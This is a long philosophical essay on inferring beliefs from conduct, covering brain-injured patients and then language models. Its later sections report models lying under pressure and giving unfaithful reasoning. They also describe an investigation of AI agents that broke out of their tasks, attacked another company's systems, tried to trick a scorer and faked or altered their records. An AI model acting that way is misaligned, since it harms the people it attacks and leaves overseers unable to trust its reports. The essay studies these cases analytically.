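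Some confabulations don't affect conduct this way. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* distinguishes four types: errors in memory tests, momentary false statements in conversation, fantastic stories, and confabulations that patients act on. If the woman who says the bridge is closed asks for her shoes so she can walk to the ferry, she believes what she told the nurse. If she soon tells a different story and neither story affects what she does, interpretationists have very little reason to ascribe either belief to her, though a representationalist might say she held each briefly.

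Schnider developed a task that distinguishes patients like the psychiatrist from others with severe memory loss. Participants look at a long series of pictures and say whether each one has already appeared in that series. The first time, they can say yes to any picture that looks familiar. In a second series, made up of the same pictures, everything looks familiar, so they have to tell the pictures already shown in this series from those they saw only in the first. Healthy people find this easy, and people with memory loss who don't confabulate do about as well the second time as the first. Patients who confuse past and present increasingly say yes to pictures that have not yet appeared in the second series. As they recovered the ability to do the task, they also stopped confabulating and knew where they were again.

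According to Schnider, every known patient of this type with damage confined to one area had it in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes, or in a region directly connected to it. He thinks this cortex signals when a memory doesn't concern the present. If so, that explains why the psychiatrist learned nothing from never finding her patients. But Dalla Barba and La Corte count more than twenty brain regions where damage has accompanied some form of confabulation. They also think a patient can confabulate only if part of the hippocampus, which is needed for forming memories, survives on at least one side. Schnider disagrees. So a doctor with only a scan could not tell that someone was confabulating, let alone which of her statements were false.

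### Patients who deny that they are paralysed

After a stroke, some people deny that one side of their body is paralysed, a condition called *anosognosia for hemiplegia*. Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, cite earlier findings that about 32 per cent of people with damage to the right side of the brain have it at first, and about 5 per cent six months later. To diagnose it, doctors ask the patient what is wrong, then ask whether his left arm is weak, and then show him that it doesn't move. Patients who admit the paralysis only at this last step, or not even then, have the condition.

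Joseph Babinski, the neurologist who named the condition in 1914, wondered whether his patients were pretending and decided that they were not. Many later doctors thought that such patients were protecting themselves from a truth they couldn't bear. If so, a patient who can't bring himself to admit that he is paralysed may still know perfectly well that he is. But denial seems to be much more common after damage to the right side of the brain than to the left (Langer and Bogousslavsky, 2025, *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*). A wish not to be disabled ought to be just as strong whichever arm is paralysed, so it can't be the whole explanation.

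However, this difference may be smaller than it looks. *Anosognosia for Motor Impairment Following Left Brain Damage* (Cocchini, Beschin and colleagues, 2009) reports that damage to the left side often disrupts language, and that researchers have often excluded people who could not manage an interview. A 2026 editorial, *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia*, says the 2009 results suggest that doctors have underestimated how often patients with left-side damage deny paralysis.

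Several experiments have tested whether patients who deny their paralysis show by their actions that they know about it. Moro, Pernigo and colleagues (2011), in *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness in patients*, asked twelve such patients to pick up a rod, a basin, an umbrella, a saucepan and a tray of glasses, and hold each one level. Someone lifting a tray with both hands puts the right hand at the right-hand end, but someone with only one good hand must hold it near the middle. All twelve patients said they would use both hands. Five nevertheless tended to put their right hand well towards the middle, as if they knew the left would not help. Two held everything at the right-hand end, and the other five did so with some objects but not others. Twelve other patients, who knew they were paralysed, said they would use one hand, and they held the objects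 in the middle.

Moro and colleagues then asked the patients who denied their paralysis to do things that need two hands, such as tying a knot or dealing cards. Three of them became noticeably more aware of the paralysis when they were about to try or while trying. None of these three was among the five who had gripped objects near the middle. One was a 78-year-old woman who had picked up every object by one end, as though her left hand worked. For four of the five actions, she realised that she would have trouble as soon as she was asked to perform them. A 73-year-old man, by contrast, had admitted almost all his difficulties in the interview, but said that he would lift the objects with both hands, and mostly took hold of them by one end.

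Another method measures how quickly patients respond. In *Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Pernigo, 2010), fourteen paralysed patients, seven of whom denied being paralysed, heard sentences with the ending missing and had to avoid completing them with the obvious word. Compared with patients who knew they were paralysed, those who denied it were especially slow when the sentence concerned disability, but not when it was unpleasant in other ways. They also said the sentences about disability had nothing to do with them. Six of the seven showed this pattern individually. According to *Implicit Selective Attention*, Nardone and colleagues found in 2007 that words connected with paralysis similarly distracted such patients from another task.

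These findings don't establish that the patients secretly believe they are paralysed. A word can disturb us without our believing anything in particular about it. The position of the hand is better evidence, because it shows that information about the paralysis is guiding an action. But the patients in Moro's experiment had had their strokes about ten weeks earlier, on average, and had probably lifted many things with one hand since then. Where they put the right hand may be a learned habit rather than a sign of belief, much as people keep reaching for a light switch in its old place long after they know it has moved.

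A patient's behaviour in other situations can help here. If he knows that his arm is paralysed, he should refuse a task that needs two hands, ask for help with his coat, and take an interest in treatment. If he does these things while denying the paralysis, we have good reason to ascribe the belief to him and doubt his words. Holding the tray in the middle is not enough on its own. Cocchini, Beschin and colleagues (2010), in *Explicit and implicit anosognosia or upper limb motor impairment*, tested thirty people with right-sided brain damage on tasks that are easier with two hands but possible with one. They found that what patients say about their paralysis can differ from what their behaviour suggests. But the patients who denied their paralysis tended to start the tasks as if both hands worked, so their behaviour often supported what they said.

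Pacella and colleagues looked for the cause of such denial in the brains of 174 stroke patients, all with a paralysed or very weak left arm. Ninety-five denied the paralysis and 79 acknowledged it. Combined damage to three networks best predicted who would deny it. These networks help to monitor movements, connect emotion with memory and ideas about oneself, and notice what is important. This may explain why showing a patient his motionless arm does so little to change his mind. But the researchers had to interview the patients first to know which brains to compare.

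### When a patient says the wrong word

Fluent aphasia, also called Wernicke's aphasia, is the language disorder that makes such interviews hardest to interpret. People with it usually speak easily and with normal rhythm, but they often use a wrong or invented word and may not notice. Many also have trouble understanding speech. If someone with fluent aphasia says "The bridge is open" but sets off for the ferry, he may well believe the bridge is closed.

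This man may have the belief but lack the right word, the reverse of Mrs T's case. A simple test can distinguish a missing word from a missing belief. A doctor puts a comb, a key and a pen on the table and asks him to name each one, to point to the one she names, and to show her what each is for. If he calls the comb a pen but runs it through his hair, he knows what it is and has used the wrong name. If he tries to write with it, he may be wrong about the object too. If he combs his hair with it but points to the key when she says "comb", he probably has trouble understanding words as well as producing them.

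The doctor interprets him much as Davidson's interpreter interpreted Sela, but Sela used her words consistently. A man who says "open" when he means "closed" in the morning may say "window" for "closed" in the afternoon, so his listeners often can't translate his words and have to rely on what he does.

Doctors associate fluent aphasia mainly with damage towards the back of the left temporal lobe, above and behind the ear. If a patient starts talking strangely after a stroke there, doctors have good reason to test whether he understands words before deciding that he is confused about the world. They also have reason not to rely on his answering "yes", since he may not have understood the question. They still have to test him, because people with similar damage can have quite different difficulties.

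### The chicken and the shovel

In split-brain surgery, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the large bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain, to relieve severe epilepsy. *A little history goes a long way* notes that patients who had recovered from the operation seemed remarkably normal, as did the cats and monkeys on which Roger Sperry performed similar surgery to find out what the fibres did. Only specially designed tests revealed the effects.

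*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes the best-known test, by Michael Gazzaniga. Each half of the brain sees the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, and the left half normally does the talking. Gazzaniga showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. The patient then pointed to related pictures, choosing a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. Gazzaniga asked him to explain his choices, but the speaking hemisphere had no information about the snow. The patient could reasonably have said he didn't know why he had chosen the shovel, but according to *Creative brains*, he explained that one needs a shovel to clean out the chicken coop.

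He said this sincerely, and he no doubt believed that shovels are useful for cleaning chicken coops, but he was wrong about why his left hand had pointed to one. Another patient, Joe, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after his right hemisphere saw the word "Texas". *Split-Brain* reports that Joe's comments showed no insight into why he had drawn it.

An observer could discover much of this from behavior alone. If Gazzaniga showed the right hemisphere twenty different pictures, the left hand would keep choosing suitable cards and the patient would keep giving reasons unrelated to what that hemisphere had seen. But an observer who didn't know about the operation might think the patient was joking or had forgotten the snow. The surgery explains why he couldn't know the real reason. Knowing the neurology helps more here than in confabulation, where anyone who knows the patient's history can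 usually see that the story is false.

It is harder to say whether the patient believed he had seen snow. The choice he made with his left hand suggests that he did, but his explanation suggests otherwise. Peacocke's example of a body under remote control raised the question of which system an action should be attributed to, and here two systems share one body. A listener can avoid a contradiction by ascribing the belief to the right hemisphere alone, but then he is no longer ascribing it to the man he is talking to.

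### Are delusions beliefs?

A man with Capgras syndrome says that an impostor has replaced his wife. He agrees that the woman looks exactly like her, but nobody can persuade him that she is his wife. Gregory Currie's "Imagination, Delusion and Hallucinations" (2000) suggests that such a man *imagines* that she is an impostor and mistakes this for belief. Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie's "In Defence of the Doxastic Conception of Delusions" (2005) and Lisa Bortolotti's *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009) hold that he believes what he says.

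On Currie's account, the man is still sincere by Moran's standard, because he says what he takes himself to believe. We would be wrong to ascribe the belief to him, even though we could trust his honesty.

The best evidence for Currie's view is that many patients don't act on their delusions. If you thought a stranger had taken your wife's place, you would want to know where your wife was. You would probably call the police and refuse to have dinner with the stranger. Many people with Capgras syndrome do none of this. They also seldom revise their other beliefs to fit the delusion, for example by asking how anyone could have found such a perfect double. This is much more like imagining than believing, since we can imagine that the house is on fire without looking for a way out.

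But other patients do act on their delusions, and some have attacked the supposed impostor. Bayne and Pacherie add that a belief leads to action only when other conditions are right. For example, a patient may decide not to call the police because he realises that they will think he is mad. Bortolotti argues that Currie's standard is too demanding even for healthy people. If a man insists that all his neighbours are thieves but leaves his door unlocked, or clings to a superstition despite all the evidence, we still say that he believes these things. Delusion also differs from imagining, which we can normally stop when we choose.

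Familiar faces normally make people sweat slightly more than unfamiliar ones do, and in 1997 Hadyn Ellis and colleagues found that this response was missing in people with Capgras syndrome. The man may therefore see his wife's face without the usual feeling of familiarity, which would explain why the idea of an impostor occurs to him. This physiological evidence does not settle the dispute, because both sides can accept the explanation and still disagree about what he does with the idea.

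Bortolotti and those who agree with her seem right about patients who rearrange their lives around a delusion. Currie's account is more plausible for a man who calls his wife an impostor every morning and then affectionately asks her what she would like for lunch. The same answer may not fit everyone with the same diagnosis.

### Unreliable about an arm, reliable about a daughter

When a patient is wrong about one thing, a listener can usually still believe other things he says. Langer and Bogousslavsky mention people who deny that they are paralysed but report back pain or a hernia accurately. Four of the twelve patients in Moro and colleagues' experiment were fully aware of all their problems except those with movement. Four also misjudged only their own abilities, and did not make the same mistake when asked about another paralysed patient sitting in front of them in a wheelchair. *Multiple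 Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness* (Bottini, Magnani and colleagues, 2018) likewise describes brain damage that affects awareness in one domain and spares it in others.

Suppose one of these people tells a nurse that his left arm is fine and that his daughter, a dentist, visited him this morning. The nurse should ignore what he says about his arm, but she has no reason yet to doubt the rest. If a confabulating patient says the same thing, she should be more careful. According to Dalla Barba and La Corte, such patients usually keep their general knowledge and basic facts about their lives, such as when they were born and where they went to school. So this patient's daughter probably is a dentist, but she may not have visited this morning.

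The diagnosis helps the nurse decide which statements to check, but the nurse still has to check them. Some of Moro's other patients were also unaware that their memory was poor or that they were confused about the date, and the nurse could find this out only by asking.

### Following instructions without moving

All these patients could speak or move. Some people with severe brain injuries open their eyes but do nothing that anyone asks. Doctors call this a *vegetative state* if the patient also shows no sign of awareness. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues studied a 23-year-old woman who had been in this state for five months. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes how they put her in an fMRI scanner and asked her to imagine playing tennis, then walking through the rooms of her home. Each instruction produced a distinct pattern of brain activity, similar to the one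 it produced in healthy volunteers.

In Owen's test, the woman's brain activity lasted for about thirty seconds, until the researchers told her to rest. An automatic reaction to the word "tennis", without understanding, would normally fade much sooner. To go on imagining tennis for that long, she had to understand what the researchers wanted and remember it. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* explains that researchers distinguish patients who follow instructions, as she did, from patients whose brains process language with no evidence that they are conscious of it.

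Martin Monti and colleagues (2010) scanned 54 patients who were in a vegetative state or showed only slight signs of awareness. Five could produce the right brain activity when asked. Doctors retested these five at the bedside and found some sign of awareness in three, but still none in the other two. One man also answered questions by imagining tennis for "yes" and walking around his home for "no". He correctly answered five out of six questions about his life, such as whether his father had a certain name. The scan showed no clear response to the sixth. Nobody had found a way to communicate with him at his bedside.

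The scanner was the only way to find out what the man believed, but the researchers used it to detect his answers to their questions, not to find a belief about his father's name stored in his brain. An interpretationist can count those answers as conduct, just as she would if he had blinked once for "yes". Like Block's paralysed woman, he still had the capacity to reply, and he had found a way to use it.

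The largest study so far, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), combined results from 353 patients at six centres. The patients had fMRI, EEG (which records electrical activity through the scalp), or both.

| | Patients | Followed instructions on fMRI or EEG |
|---|---|---|
| No visible response to instructions | 241 | 60 (25%) |
| Visible response to instructions | 112 | 43 (38%) |

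A quarter of the people who seemed unable to follow instructions could follow them in the scanner or on EEG. They were younger on average than the rest, and their injuries more often came from an accident or a blow than from an illness such as a stroke. The proportion ranged from 2 to 45 per cent between centres, which recruited and tested patients differently, so the overall figure may not apply elsewhere. Bodien and colleagues cite earlier studies in which patients who followed instructions in this way recovered faster and were doing better a year after their injury.

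The 112 people in the second row of the table could visibly respond to instructions or speak intelligibly, yet the machines failed to detect a response in more than 60 per cent of them, so a negative result does not show that a person cannot respond. The researchers had set their methods to avoid false alarms, which may have contributed to the missed responses, as may the task itself, since imagining something for a long time is harder than squeezing a hand once. The centres had first tried the methods on healthy volunteers, who could say whether they had done as asked, and some of them also showed no response.

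Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a silent patient understands her. If the scan detects 38 per cent of patients who understand, and never gives a false positive, a negative result lowers that chance only to about 38 per cent. She would be rash to tell the family that he is not conscious, or to rely on that result in deciding whether to withdraw life support. But if the scan shows him imagining tennis whenever she asks, and resting whenever she tells him to stop, she should start talking to him.

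## Language models: what outputs alone can show

A language model can talk about almost anything, and its listeners have to work out whether it has any beliefs that its words express. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, observes that if people gave such replies, we would assume that they wanted to cooperate and believed their replies were cooperative. He asks whether we should assume the same of these programs.

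### Why fluent assertion counts for less

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the two stages in which engineers usually make a conversational model. First, they train a network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, adjusting its connections to reduce its errors. The resulting network can continue almost any text plausibly but can't reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Then they train it further on sample questions and replies, and on people's rankings of its answers, so that it favours answers that seem helpful, honest and harmless.

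Both stages of training weaken the connection between assertion and belief. In the first, a model learns to talk about bridges from text by people who had seen them. It might produce "The bridge is closed" because that is a common reply to questions about routes, even if nothing in it keeps track of the bridge. The second stage shapes the model's tone, so a confident tone partly reflects what the people ranking its answers preferred. A company could train a model to say "I firmly believe" or to deny that it believes anything, and neither statement would be good evidence of whether it has beliefs.

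This doesn't show that models have no beliefs, and Millière and Buckner reject the common argument that a system trained to predict words can do nothing else. But they regard a good test result as evidence of ability that later findings could overturn, since the model may have seen the questions in training, or the right answers may share some superficial feature. To rule out these explanations without examining the model's inner mechanism, researchers have to ask new questions and vary them carefully.

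### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026) did this on a large scale in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked whether language models meet the interpretationist standard, as Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman stated it in 2025, without deciding whether that standard is right.

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains and asked sixteen questions about every case. Each case contains one unknown with two possible answers. In the first domain, the model reads a real patient's profile, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads what one player knows partway through a game of Werewolf, whose players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown is whether a particular player is one. In the third, it reads about a social-science experiment with two conditions,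 and the unknown is which condition produced the higher average result.

| Kind of question | How many | Example for the kidney patient |
|---|---|---|
| Probability as a number | 1 | How probable is the disease, from 0 to 1? |
| Likelihood in words | 1 | From "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| Range of probability | 1 | Which of five ranges contains it? |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should a doctor screen this patient? |
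| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least a third |
| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing the disease is twice as bad as a needless test |
| Bet | 4 | Gain 2 points if the patient has it, lose 1 if not |

The last three examples in the table describe the same choice. A bet that gains two points or loses one is worth taking if the probability of winning is above one third, and the stakes in the row above it give the same threshold. Stating the stakes also avoids the problem with Karl, whose choice of the ferry told us little about his beliefs if he simply liked boats. The instructions specify what the model should aim for, so if it follows them, its decisions reveal more about what it believes.

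Smolin and Wilder suppose that one hidden number between 0 and 1 lies behind all sixteen answers to a case, and they read it as the model's degree of belief. They treat the answers as otherwise independent, so this number has to account for everything the answers have in common. Because a single number could encode any behaviour if the code were complicated enough, they allow only simple formulas in which a higher belief always makes the model more likely to act. Wilder gives the reason for this restriction in a separate essay, arguing that we can make any behaviour look rational by inventing strange enough beliefs and desires, so a system's being predictable isn't enough to attribute beliefs to it.

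In the strictest version, the formula for a decision is

log-odds of acting = intercept + slope × (log-odds of the belief − log-odds of the threshold)

where log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The intercept measures any general readiness to act, and the slope measures how sharply the decision depends on the belief. Suppose a model's other answers suggest a belief of 0.7 that the patient is ill, its instructions set a threshold of one third, the intercept is 0 and the slope is 2. The odds for the belief are 0.7 to 0.3, which gives log-odds of 0.85. The odds for the threshold are 1 to 2, which gives −0.69. The difference is 1.54, and doubling it gives 3.08, or odds of about 22 to 1. The model should therefore recommend screening with a probability of about 0.96. If its belief were only 0.1, the same calculation would give about 0.05.

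### How well the number predicts

Smolin and Wilder fitted their formulas to some of the cases and tested them on others. For each test case, they inferred the hidden number from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. One measure was how often the predictions correctly ordered two cases that a model had answered differently. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Weaker models did much worse, and scores broadly rose with general capability.

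They then tried predicting decisions with a wording or from a domain that the formulas had not covered. Predictions were still very accurate for the strongest models but got noticeably worse for weaker ones. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible formulas did not detectably improve the predictions for any model.

For the best models, the answer to "How probable is it?" had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Someone who wants to know what such a model believes about a case like these can ask it. The weaker models' stated probabilities were a poorer guide. These models were also more easily swayed by wording, and often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the same decision when the instructions gave a threshold. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model may still have a degree of belief, but does not turn it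 into decisions as its instructions require. People, too, may decline a bet on something they say is likely.

They also checked whether a model's decisions tracked the truth better than the inferred belief did, which would mean the model was using information that the hidden number left out. They found very little of this in the most capable models. However, the main test doesn't require the belief to be true, so a model that was wrong about every patient could score perfectly if it was wrong in the same way in all sixteen answers.

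This is good evidence for an interpretationist, because the sixteen answers are of different kinds and one belief predicts them all. But a hospital's risk calculator could also pass in the kidney cases. It could give perfectly consistent answers by computing a probability from the patient's profile and comparing it with any threshold. The models also dealt with games and experiments, which the calculator doesn't cover, so the case that they have beliefs is stronger. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that they studied only single decisions about one unknown, not projects in which a model has to act on a belief for days. They add that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything, and that whatever produces the results may work quite differently from human belief.

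Tests like these also can't distinguish a speaker's belief from a consistent pretence. If a model consistently pretended to think that a patient was healthy, all sixteen answers would fit the pretended belief, and the hidden number would measure the pretence. Nobody had given the models in these tests a reason to mislead.

### Asking with and without pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, gave models a reason to say something false. Suppose a model writes public statements for a ferry company that would like people to think a bridge is closed. If the model tells a journalist that the bridge is closed, but says it is open when someone asks neutrally, its answers conflict. The benchmark contains 1,500 situations of roughly this kind, each about a fact that researchers could check.

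Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it is under no pressure to lie. They ask a neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no facts, add two indirect questions. If the answers disagree, they record that the model has no belief and do not count its statement as a lie. They count evasive answers separately. A second language model classifies each answer by which version of the fact it supports. People labelled 150 examples by hand, and their final verdicts matched those of the automatic procedure in 86.4 per cent of cases.

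Of ten leading models from early 2025, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63 per cent of the situations, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in about 27 per cent. Companies have since replaced these models, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The method is still useful because it measures honesty separately from knowledge. In a comparison of 27 models, those trained with more computing power knew more of the facts but tended to lie more often. Counting only true answers to neutral questions would have made the larger models look more honest.

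A model that gives conflicting answers is like the liar who tells his listener one thing and his friend on the telephone another. We can find these conflicts without looking inside the model, and they show that at least one answer is a bad guide to what it believes. It is less clear that they show lying. Ren and colleagues define a lie as requiring an intention to mislead, but they built that intention into the situations instead of testing for it in each answer. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of situation, which include continuing a draft that already contains falsehoods and writing disinformation on request. A press officer who drafts a false statement for her employer may be doing something wrong, but she isn't necessarily asserting it herself.

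The neutral answer can also mislead. If training had given a model a lasting reason to hide something, it might give the same false answer with or without pressure, and the benchmark would count it as honest. Smolin and Wilder found that a strong model's stated probabilities predict its decisions, which makes it more reasonable to treat neutral answers as beliefs. But their results can't help with a model whose decisions are part of the same pretence.

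### Does the stated reasoning name what changed the answer?

Many recent models write out their reasoning, often called a *chain of thought*, before giving a final answer. This reasoning may not show why the model answered as it did. Gazzaniga's split-brain patient was sincerely wrong about why he had pointed to the shovel, and Gazzaniga could tell because he had chosen the pictures. Researchers can test a model's reasoning in a similar way, by planting something that influences its answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

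In 2025, Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a professor's opinion, a suggestive pattern, or an answer the model had supposedly given earlier. According to Richard Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's only 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length was not a sign of candour.

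Young tested twelve models that anyone can download, using the same six types of hint. The rate at which they acknowledged following a hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models, and varied more with a model's family and training than with its size. Models were least likely to acknowledge following an answer they had supposedly given earlier.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Reasoning can mention the professor without admitting that his opinion affected the answer. Young reports that three automatic ways of judging the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and that on the professor hints some of them agreed barely more often than chance. Ranking two models whose scores differ by a few points would therefore be unwise.

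A second study, Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), compared models' reasoning with the final answer that a user reads. It took 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer suggested by a hint, and searched both the reasoning and the final answer for words connected with the hint.

| | Final answer mentions the hint | Final answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
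| Reasoning does not | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In more than half of the cases, a user who saw only the answer would have missed something in the reasoning. One model mentioned the hint in none of its 819 final answers, although it did so in its reasoning 93 per cent of the time. Young hypothesises that training produces this difference without any intention to deceive, because companies often reward models for the final answer alone.

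His word search is crude, as he partly acknowledges. It misses paraphrases, and words on his list such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation" can easily occur in reasoning unrelated to a hint. Some models may also have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint, in which case there was no influence to report. The gap between reasoning and answer is so large that it is probably real despite these problems, but the exact percentages may be inaccurate.

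Mismatches also occur when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two questions that logically require different answers, and support it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length did this less often, but still did it sometimes.

A model that doesn't mention the hint may still believe its answer. A student who hears that her professor favours C, and then finds arguments for C, may be convinced by them and forget what started her looking. The tests cast doubt on the model's account of why it answered as it did, which is separate from what it believes, and they don't reveal the true account. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites a remark by Parcalabescu and Frank that such tests can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs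 are consistent, not how it works inside. When reasoning and conduct conflict, we know that something other than the stated reasons played a part, but when they agree, either the stated reasons are the real ones or the researchers may not have planted the right hint.

### Whose belief is it?

Suppose three people are talking to the same language model in separate conversations. The first has pasted in this morning's council notice, and the model tells him that the bridge is closed. The second has pasted in nothing, and the model tells her to drive across. The third has asked it to play a stubborn ferry captain who insists that the bridge collapsed years ago, and it does. If all three statements express the beliefs of a single believer, those beliefs badly contradict one another.

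The same trained network underlies all three conversations. But a belief might belong to a single conversation, meaning the network together with the text it has received and produced so far, or to a character the network has adopted, rather than to the network itself. Smolin and Wilder mention work by Goldstein and Lederman (2025), David Chalmers (2025), and Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin (2026) on these possibilities. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. On his view, the two drivers are talking to different entities, each with its own quasi-beliefs, so the conflicting directions they receive involve no more inconsistency than the answers of two cashiers who have heard different news.

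Smolin and Wilder offer a way to measure how much such entities have in common. They gave two models thirty cases from each domain and had them reason about each case five times without stating a probability. Then they asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. In a related test, they predicted a model's decisions from answers that followed the same reasoning, and then from answers that followed different reasoning about the same case. Predictions based on the same reasoning were usually better, sometimes much better, but those based on different reasoning still worked to some extent. Conversations with the same network therefore tend to share beliefs, but each can also form its own as it proceeds.

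This doesn't prove that each conversation contains a separate believer. If we could send a juror back to the start of her deliberations five times, she might reach five somewhat different conclusions while remaining the same juror. The stronger reason to separate the conversations is that neither can draw on what happened in the other. A juror who changes her mind on Tuesday remembers what she thought on Monday and can explain the change. Unless an engineer has connected the two conversations, the second driver's contains nothing about the first driver's notice.

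The answer affects what the pressure tests show. Ren and colleagues compare a statement in one conversation with neutral answers in others, and often give the model a role to play in the first. If beliefs belong to conversations or characters, the ferry company's spokesman may not be contradicting any belief of his own. To show that he is lying, we would want evidence from the same conversation, and Ren and colleagues provide some. After GPT-4o had made its statements under pressure, they asked it, outside the role, whether what it had just said was true. In 83.6 per cent of cases, its replies agreed with their verdict on whether it had lied. This is not conclusive, because a model can recognise that an earlier statement is false without having known it was false when producing it.

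When a user asks a model to play a ferry captain, everyone knows the captain is a character, and the user should no more ascribe the captain's opinions to the model than a theatre audience ascribes Iago's to the actor. Ascribing beliefs is much harder with the helpful assistant that most people talk to, because it may itself be a character that the network learned to play in training. An interpretationist can say that if this character's beliefs predict the conversation in all circumstances, they are the only beliefs a user needs to ascribe. But if another character sometimes replaces it under pressure, the user has to know which one is answering.

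### Reading motives from logs

In August 2026, investigators had to attribute beliefs and motives to language models that had been working without a human partner. OpenAI had been testing agents, programs in which a model chooses and carries out its own actions, on computer-security tasks. In July, many of them broke out of their assigned tasks and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examine what the agents had written. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files they had sent one another.

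Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes that would count as solutions to their tasks, yet many did not submit them. The investigators concluded that the agents believed an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had found the code improperly. As METR understands it, OpenAI had set up no such check. The false belief explains why the agents held back the codes, warned newcomers not to look at them, and spent days trying to alter their records. Sela's interpreter reasoned the same way when he concluded that she believed an open bridge was closed.

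The investigators also asked why agents had joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the reason agents gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or wanted shared equipment and passwords. The investigators attributed these motives to individual agents, although most of them ran on the same internal model. This seems right, since the agents took different names and asked one another for information. It would be hard to understand why one agent questioned another if they were a single believer who already knew the answer.

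These findings call for caution, partly because the transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and METR describes those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report notes otherwise. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the agents being studied had successfully faked the record of some of their actions, apparently in small trials.

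The first of the two main findings about motives is more secure than the second. It is clear from the agents' reasoning, their messages to one another and their actions that they wanted to trick the scorer. Greenblatt adds that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The evidence for this is mostly that the investigators searched for signs of such a motive and seldom found them. But the tests with planted hints show that something can influence a model without appearing in its written reasoning, and these agents thought that a scorer would be reading theirs.

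## Language models: what access to the internals adds

An agent that expects a scorer to read its reasoning has a motive to leave things out. A network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, are not produced for anyone to read, so researchers have hoped to learn from them what a model takes to be true, regardless of what it says. They usually use a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to detect one property from the activations.

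### How researchers build a probe

A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer recalculates a word's numbers from its current numbers and those of the words before it, so only the last word's numbers can reflect the whole statement. Researchers usually record these at a fairly late layer, when the model has had a chance to process the grammar and meaning. They do this for many statements that they have labelled true or false, fit a classifier that separates the two groups using only the numbers, and test it on new statements.

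Real activations contain thousands of numbers for each word. Suppose there were only two.

| Statement | Label | First number | Second number | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | 4 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Rome is in Italy | True | 5 | 3 | 0.97 |
| Paris is in Italy | False | 1 | 2 | 0.03 |
| Rome is in France | False | 2 | 4 | 0.03 |

On a graph, a straight line separates the two true statements from the two false ones. The probe doubles the first number, then subtracts the second number and 3.5. This gives a score *s* of 3.5 for the true statements and −3.5 for the false ones, and the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. We then test the probe on the activations for a new statement, "Madrid is in Spain". If they are 4 and 2, the score is 2.5 and the output is 0.92, so the probe correctly classifies the statement as true.

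### Labelled sentences and unlabelled questions

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built a probe of this kind in 2023. They collected 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions, such as the false statement that Alan Turing invented the power loom. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they took activations from five layers of two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, and trained a small neural network on five topics, then tested it on the sixth. If the network still worked, it must have learned more than patterns specific to the training topics.

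In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on a larger model. Their best probes classified between 69 and 97 per cent of statements correctly, depending on the topic and layer.

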